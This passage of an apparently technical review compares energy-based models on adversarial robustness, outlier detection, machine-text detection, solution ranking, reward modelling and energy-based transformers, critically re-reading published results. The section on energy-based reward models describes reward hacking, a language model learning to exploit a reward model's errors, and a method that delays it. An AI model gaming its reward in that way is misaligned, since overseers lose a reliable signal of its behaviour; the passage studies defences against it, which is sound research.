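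Later tests used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and made the difference clearer. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports robust accuracies of 40.5% for JEM and 31.93% for SADA-JEM, compared with 75.73% for adversarial training, when the total change to the input is limited to 0.5. SADA-JEM classifies and generates better than JEM, so improving the energy training did not reliably improve robustness. Jiang and colleagues report only 4.28% for JEM when each pixel can change by up to 8 levels, which allows much larger changes overall.

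### Combining the two kinds of training

#### EB-JDAT: closing the energy gap

Jiang and colleagues' hybrid, EB-JDAT, has three parts. It trains the density with Langevin samples, as JEM does, and trains the classifier on altered images. It also searches near each training image for a version with high energy and reduces the difference between the two energies. (The published updates for the density and the energy gap have the same sign, although one should lower the energy of real images relative to the comparison images and the other should raise it. At least one must be a misprint.)

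The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack, which could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels. LAS-AWP had the highest robust accuracy of the adversarial training methods that used no generated images. "Better DM" also trained on a million images from a diffusion model. A lower FID means better generated images.

| Model | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.90 | 4.28 | 38.40 |
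| JEM++ | 93.73 | 41.06 | 37.12 |
| LAS-AWP | 87.74 | 55.52 | – |
| Better DM | 91.12 | 63.35 | – |
| EB-JDAT on JEM++, no energy terms | 88.95 | 62.96 | 173.53 |
| EB-JDAT on JEM++ | 90.37 | 64.61 | 39.67 |
| EB-JDAT on SADA-JEM | 90.39 | 66.30 | 27.42 |

EB-JDAT had the highest robust accuracy and lost only a few points of ordinary accuracy compared with the JEMs. It took about 67 GPU hours, against an estimated 1,438 for Better DM. But on CIFAR-100, EB-JDAT and Better DM were almost tied, with robust accuracies of 35.63% and 35.65%.

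Training on altered images without the energy terms reached 62.96% robust accuracy, over seven points above LAS-AWP, so most of EB-JDAT's lead must come from other features of its training setup. The energy terms added 1.65 points of robust accuracy and 1.42 points of ordinary accuracy. They also prevented the training collapse that otherwise occurred after 41 passes over the data, and accounted for nearly all of the improvement in generated images.

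#### DAT: replacing the Langevin sampler

Yin and colleagues' method, dual adversarial training (DAT), starts from an adversarially trained classifier. It takes photographs from an outlier collection, changes them by gradient steps until they have low energy, and trains the network to tell them from real training images. For a real image x and a changed outlier x′, the added loss is

log(1 + exp(E(x))) + log(1 + exp(−E(x′)))

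At an energy of −3, a real image adds 0.05 to the loss and an altered outlier adds 3.05. Unlike the margin loss of Liu and colleagues, this loss contrasts real images with outliers to which the network currently assigns the lowest energy.

The loss also limits the damage from extreme samples. The gradient for a sample x′ includes a factor of 1 / (1 + exp(E(x′))), which is practically zero at an energy of 40. Samples approached that energy when Knopov's JEMs collapsed. Yin and colleagues saw no divergence in five runs on each of three datasets.

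The drawback is that the energy no longer represents density. With perfect training, every familiar image would have an energy of exactly 0, and every other image would have an energy of 0 or more. Some outliers could therefore have the same energy as familiar images, which is the weakness of the energy-based GAN.

The next table compares DAT with adversarial training alone. Robust accuracy is accuracy on altered inputs, with the total change limited to 0.5 for CIFAR and 3 for ResNet-50, and the change per pixel limited to 4 levels for ConvNeXt-L, a large modern convolutional network.

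| Data and network | Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 92.43 | 75.73 | 28.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | DAT | 91.92 | 75.75 | 9.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 72.16 | 47.78 | 23.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | DAT | 65.76 | 45.94 | 10.73 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 64.91 | 39.96 | 15.12 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | DAT | 61.31 | 39.96 | 6.87 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | Adversarial | 78.25 | 59.40 | 44.46 |
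| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | DAT | 76.58 | 57.94 | 4.11 |

DAT greatly improved the generated images and worked at 256 × 256 pixels, a size that earlier JEMs could not handle. But it never improved robust accuracy by more than 0.02 points, and it lowered ordinary accuracy in every comparison. The apparent large gain for ConvNeXt-L in the paper's main ImageNet table, from 33.38% to 56.40%, disappears when both networks train and face attacks under the per-pixel limit, as in the table above. In the main table, the adversarially trained network had trained against per-pixel changes, while the DAT version and the attack both used a limit on the total change.

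More gradient steps in training improved image quality on CIFAR-10, bringing FID to 7.57, but reduced accuracy to 90.72% and robust accuracy to 74.65%. Calibration error fell from 3.39% to 1.73% on CIFAR-10 but rose from 4.23% to 18.35% on CIFAR-100, so the good calibration of the original JEM did not carry over.

### Outliers altered to look familiar

An opponent can also alter an outlier so that a detector accepts it. Yin and colleagues tested this on 1,024 images from each outlier set, targeting each detector's own score. The table gives AUROC for CIFAR-10 models before and after the changes, with the total change limited to 1.

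| Training and score | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, confidence | 0.88 → 0.19 | 0.89 → 0.07 | 0.12 → 0.03 |
| Adversarial, confidence | 0.88 → 0.64 | 0.96 → 0.83 | 0.85 → 0.79 |
| DAT, confidence | 0.87 → 0.65 | 0.96 → 0.83 | 0.89 → 0.83 |
| DAT, energy | 0.85 → 0.66 | 0.80 → 0.60 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| RATIO, confidence | 0.92 → 0.75 | 0.98 → 0.91 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

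JEM's confidence became much worse than guessing at separating altered house numbers from real CIFAR-10 images. It was higher for the altered house number in 93% of pairs. The comparison doesn't include JEM's energy score. DAT's energy score stayed above chance, but it was far worse at detecting house numbers than the same network's confidence, even before the images were altered.

Adversarially training the classifier protected its confidence score considerably, even though the training included no outliers. RATIO, which Maximilian Augustin and colleagues introduced in 2020, also trains the detector's response, using a form of outlier exposure that first alters the example outliers to raise the network's confidence. RATIO gave the best results on CIFAR-10.

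Protection against altered inputs depended on the dataset. When CIFAR-100 models used confidence to detect altered CIFAR-10 images, DAT had the highest AUROC, but at 0.51 it was about as good as guessing. Adversarial training scored 0.41 and RATIO scored 0.38.

### From small perturbations to natural shifts

A natural shift can be much larger than the changes a robust classifier trains on. For example, brightening a CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of the full range changes it by an L2 distance of about 5.5, 11 times the usual limit of 0.5. Robustness to every small change therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to a large one, even if people can still easily recognize the image.

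Yin and colleagues measured error rates on CIFAR-10-C for each of the 15 kinds of damage, averaged over the five severities. The last row of the table is the plain average of those 15 rates. (The paper's own summary figures, which it calls mCE, are about four points higher and do not match this average.)

| Images | Adversarial training | DAT, 40 steps | DAT, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 7.57 | 8.14 | 9.28 |
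| Pixelation | 9.51 | 9.65 | 11.08 |
| Gaussian noise | 21.30 | 20.52 | 20.63 |
| Fog | 24.75 | 26.67 | 29.45 |
| Low contrast | 33.31 | 32.89 | 36.24 |
| Average over all damage | 15.76 | 15.90 | 17.44 |

The adversarially trained network performed well on pixelated images but made more than three times as many errors on foggy images as on undamaged ones. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary classifier, so we can't tell how much adversarial training itself helped. In the test-time adaptation studies, two networks without adaptation had average errors of about 21% and 11% on the same benchmark, which suggests that an average error of 15.76% is not exceptional. However, those networks differed in architecture and training.

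This comparison is more informative about the energy term because DAT started from the same adversarially trained network. Adding the term slightly reduced errors under noise but increased them in fog, and the average error barely changed. With 50 steps, the average error rose by 1.7 points, the same increase as on undamaged images.

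## Do energy-based discriminators generalise better on text?

In the image experiments, Langevin sampling produced negative examples by slightly changing pixel values. This doesn't work for text, because a sentence is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and there is no token a tenth of the way from "cat" to "truck". Researchers therefore usually take negative examples of text from a language model, which can generate plausible sentences.

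### Separating human from machine text

Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues (2019), in *Real or Fake?*, ran an early test of this approach. Each 160-token example contained 120 or 140 tokens of human text, followed by either the original continuation or one written by a language model. Some language models worked backwards and wrote the opening instead. The energy function had to give the human version lower energy.

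For a human text x and a machine text x′, the loss in its standard form is

log(1 + exp(E(x))) + log(1 + exp(−E(x′)))

Yin and colleagues later used the same loss in DAT. This loss is the ordinary binary classification loss. If we define the probability that a human wrote a text as P = 1 / (1 + exp(E)), the first term is −log P for the human text and the second is −log(1 − P) for the machine text. So any advantage over an ordinary classifier would have to come from the choice of negatives.

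If the discriminator is trained perfectly on equal numbers of human and machine texts, its energy E is log(p_machine / p_human), another density ratio. Multiplying the language model's probability for a text by exp(−E) would recover the human probability. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues, 2020) used this idea to correct language models, and the combined models did better in perplexity and human ratings.

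In the 2019 experiments, the energy function did well on text like its training data. A transformer reached 91.7% accuracy on fiction, 88.4% on news and 76.4% on Wikipedia. Guessing would score 50%, and using the language model's own log-probability as the energy scored only 50.5 to 57.1%.

#### Changing the generator

Bakhtin and colleagues first changed the architecture of the generator, the language model that writes the fake text. They used a convolutional network and a small transformer, both trained on Wikipedia. On convolutional text, an energy function trained against the convolutional generator had an accuracy of 92.9%, and one trained against the transformer had 86.5%, so training against the other generator lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. On transformer text, the equivalent drop was 6.7 points. Bakhtin and colleagues instead report a mild drop of 1.4 points, because the energy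 function trained against the transformer had an accuracy of 87.9% on transformer text. That comparison understates the effect of changing the generator, since convolutional text was easier to detect.

Accuracy fell much more when the text came from a larger generator. The energy function trained on all three corpora was 88.5% accurate on news text from a generator with 203 million parameters, but only 65.4% accurate on news text from one about seven times as large. The accuracy of a bigger energy function fell even further, from 94.1% to 64.7%.

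Accuracy also depended on how the generator sampled its text. The training negatives came from top-k sampling, in which the generator draws each token from the k most likely ones (here, ten). On text from the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model the energy function had not trained against, accuracy was 93.25% with top-k sampling and 66.04% with unrestricted sampling. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 88.29% on the unrestricted text because it had trained on such text.

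#### Changing the corpus

Changing the corpus changes both the human text and the text the generator has learned to imitate. The table gives accuracy for each combination.

| Training text | Fiction | News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 91.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| News | 60.6 | 88.4 | 65.5 |
| Wikipedia | 70.9 | 73.6 | 76.4 |
| All three | 90.4 | 88.5 | 80.9 |

Training on a different corpus from the one used for testing lowered accuracy by 11 to 31 points. Training on all three corpora nearly restored the best accuracy on fiction and improved it on Wikipedia, but the discriminator had then seen text from every corpus it was tested on. When the test corpus was left out of training, training on both of the others gave accuracy 0 to 2.8 points higher than training on the better one alone.

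Bakhtin and colleagues also found that random text got lower energy than human text, and that replacing or swapping words in human text lowered its energy. They conclude that the function had learned the regularities of generated text rather than real text. This makes sense for a density ratio, since neither source produces random text, so training doesn't constrain its energy. But this behaviour makes the function useless for detecting unfamiliar text in general.

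The choice of negatives mattered more than their number. For a smaller energy function on fiction, using three random negatives per example instead of one raised accuracy from 82.9% to 84.2%, and using only the lowest-energy of the three raised it to 84.6%. Fine-tuning on text from the smallest GPT-2, including unrestricted samples, produced a much larger gain, raising accuracy on unrestricted text from the largest GPT-2 from 61.29% to 91.76%.

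Later detectors have had similar problems. In 2024 Liam Dugan and colleagues released RAID, a benchmark with millions of machine-written texts, and found that unfamiliar generators and changes in sampling easily fooled current detectors.

### Ranking chains of reasoning

A language model can write many solutions to the same maths problem, some right and some wrong. In *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025; not the group that developed EB-JDAT) train an energy function to choose among them. Their model, EORM, takes a question with a worked solution and outputs a single energy. The system submits the solution with the lowest energy.

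The negatives here are incorrect solutions to the same problem. For a correct solution y₊ and an incorrect one y₋, the loss is

log(1 + exp(E(y₊) − E(y₋)))

averaged over all such pairs. If the energies are −2 and 1, the loss is 0.05, and if they are the other way round, it is 3.05. Now write the score s = −E. The loss becomes −log σ(s₊ − s₋), where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, the usual way to train a reward model, which scores a language model's responses. It is also binary cross-entropy on the question of which solution in the pair is correct. Jiang and colleagues point out both equivalences themselves. Flipping the sign of an ordinary reward model's score would therefore give the same model.

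The loss depends only on differences between solutions to the same problem, so a high energy need not mean that the problem is unfamiliar.

EORM was trained on about 15 million solutions that five language models wrote to problems from GSM8K (school maths) and MATH (competition maths). The shifted test used problems from four other sources: the American competitions AIME 2024 and AMC, the SAT, and the Chinese university entrance exam. EORM chose from 64 solutions to each problem. The table gives average accuracy over the four sources.

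| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 37.2 | 61.1 |
| TTRL | 46.5 | 73.5 |
| EORM | 49.9 | 74.3 |
| EORM, without this model's solutions in training | 40.5 | 64.4 |

Much of the gain of about 13 points over no ranking could come from having 64 attempts. Suppose 40% of a model's solutions to a problem reach the right answer and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%. A majority vote over 64 attempts would almost always be right without an energy function, compared with 40% of the time for a single attempt. The comparison doesn't include a majority vote over the same solutions or a ranker trained with another loss.

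TTRL, the closest substitute, trains the language model on the test problems, using the majority answer as the label. EORM beat TTRL by 3.4 points with Llama and 0.8 with Qwen. These margins are small for tests of this size. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so Llama's rise there from 3.3% to 10.0% is a change from one correct answer to three.

The last row of the table is more worrying, because the gain shrank to 3.3 points for both models when Jiang and colleagues left a model's solutions out of the training data and then ranked them. On GSM8K, a familiar set of problems, the gain disappeared for Llama. Accuracy was 76.6% with or without ranking, compared with 90.7% when EORM had trained on Llama's solutions. Changing the source of the text removed much of the benefit, as it did in machine-text detection.

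### An energy over rewards

Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, start from a trained reward model and contrast numbers instead of texts. Developers often train a language model to earn high rewards, but the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, a problem known as reward hacking.

Their method, EBRM, adds a small network on top of the reward model. The network takes the internal features of a response and a possible reward, and should assign them low energy if they fit. In training, the positive example is the original model's reward for the response, with a little noise added. The negatives are 768 random rewards drawn from a bell curve around it. The loss is a form of noise-contrastive estimation, which trains the network to classify which of the 769 rewards came from the reward model.

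At test time, EBRM takes up to 50 gradient steps to find the reward with the lowest energy for the response. This works because a reward, unlike a sentence, can change by small amounts. In one example, a user asks for a speech arguing that one gender is superior. The original model scored a refusal at 7.10 and a compliant speech at 10.59. EBRM changed these scores to 6.46 and 0.49, so the refusal ranked higher.

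Lochab and Zhang tested the method on two benchmarks of human preferences, RMB and RewardBench, neither of which supplied its training data. The table gives average scores before and after adding EBRM.

| Original reward model | RMB | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| 44 million parameters | 42.66 → 45.98 | 55.10 → 56.16 |
| 1.3 billion | 38.77 → 41.12 | 58.18 → 59.13 |
| 2.6 billion | 40.13 → 42.63 | 57.02 → 58.22 |
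| 8 billion | 66.69 → 66.86 | 93.14 → 93.43 |

The largest gain, 5.97 points, was for the smallest model at choosing the less harmful of two responses. But that model started at 52.14% on that task, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and its accuracy on the chat part of RewardBench fell from 81.01% to 78.21%. The 8-billion-parameter model was much better to begin with and had almost no room to improve.

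EBRM also beat ensembles of three reward models at the smaller sizes, though on RMB the ensembles did worse on average than a single model. When the researchers trained a language model against the smallest reward model, EBRM delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it.

It isn't clear that the improvement comes from the energy. Before training, Lochab and Zhang discarded the roughly 25% of response pairs that the original model ranked differently from the human annotators. The new network therefore learned only from pairs that the original model got right, and the human labels influenced its training through this filter. EBRM also starts its search from a random value between −2 and 2 whenever the original reward lies outside that range. For the smallest model, training rewards had a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 2.31, so about 40% would lie outside the range if they followed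 a bell curve. A small network trained on the same filtered data to predict the reward directly might smooth out errors just as well, but the ablations don't include one.

### Energy-based transformers

An energy-based transformer uses energy to predict the next token. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, avoid the problem of discrete text by changing the prediction, not the text. The prediction is a distribution over all possible next tokens, which can change gradually:

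1. Start with a random prediction ŷ.
2. Compute the energy E(x, ŷ) of the prediction together with the preceding text x.
3. Move ŷ a step downhill in energy, and repeat (two or three steps in training).
4. Compare the final prediction with the actual next token, using cross-entropy, and adjust the network so that the steps end closer to it.

Gladstone and colleagues train without explicit negatives because a large space contains too many wrong predictions to raise the energy of each one. The loss is the same as in ordinary language models, and only the way the model reaches its prediction differs.

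As with an ordinary classifier, this training doesn't determine the overall energy level, because the steps depend only on the energy's slope with respect to ŷ. Energies can rank predictions for one text, but training doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar text will have higher energy than a familiar one. The paper does show an example where a random sequence has higher energy than an ordinary sentence.

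The shifted test measured perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing evenly among 50 tokens. The baseline was a standard transformer with the same training setup.

| Text | Standard transformer | Energy-based transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Web text, as in training | 31.36 | 33.43 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 49.6 | 43.3 |
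| SQuAD (reading questions) | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| BigBench maths questions | 79.8 | 72.6 |
| BigBench Dyck (matching brackets) | 131.5 | 125.3 |

The energy-based model was worse on familiar text but 5 to 13% better on three of the four shifted sets. Better performance on familiar text can't explain these gains, which makes them more interesting than an improvement on everything. However, the models were tiny by current standards (the appendix gives both 6 million and 49 million parameters), and lower perplexity on maths problems doesn't mean more correct answers.

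The two kinds of model also used different amounts of computation. In the paper's main scaling experiments, two-step energy-based transformers needed about 6.66 times as much computation in training as standard transformers of the same size. The energy-based models in the table used a different setup, in which the amount of computation varied, but they also had to take several steps for each prediction.

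#### Energy or extra steps?

An energy-based transformer can also take more steps at test time, or make several predictions and keep the one with the lowest energy. Together these improved perplexity by up to 29%, and the gains were larger on text further from the training data. The researchers measured that distance by perplexity, though, so the "furthest" texts also had the most room for improvement.

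An ablation on the bracket-matching task helps separate the two effects. With the full training method, extra steps alone improved perplexity by 7.19%, and also choosing the lowest-energy prediction raised the improvement to 18.7%. When Gladstone and colleagues left the random noise out of the training steps, extra steps alone improved perplexity by 17.2%, and choosing by energy added nothing. So most of the benefit was available without using the energy to compare predictions.

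Repeated steps don't require an energy function either. A recurrent transformer applies the same layers repeatedly and computes each update directly instead of following the slope of an energy. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) tested this on state tracking, in which a model must follow a series of changes. After training on sequences of 2 to 10 steps, a recurrent model solved 35.1% of those with 20 to 40 steps, while a transformer with seven separate layers solved none. The recurrent model was wider, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the result makes a recurrent transformer with the same computing budget the natural baseline for an energy-based one. On text, Gladstone and colleagues compared theirs only with a standard transformer, which makes each prediction in a single pass.
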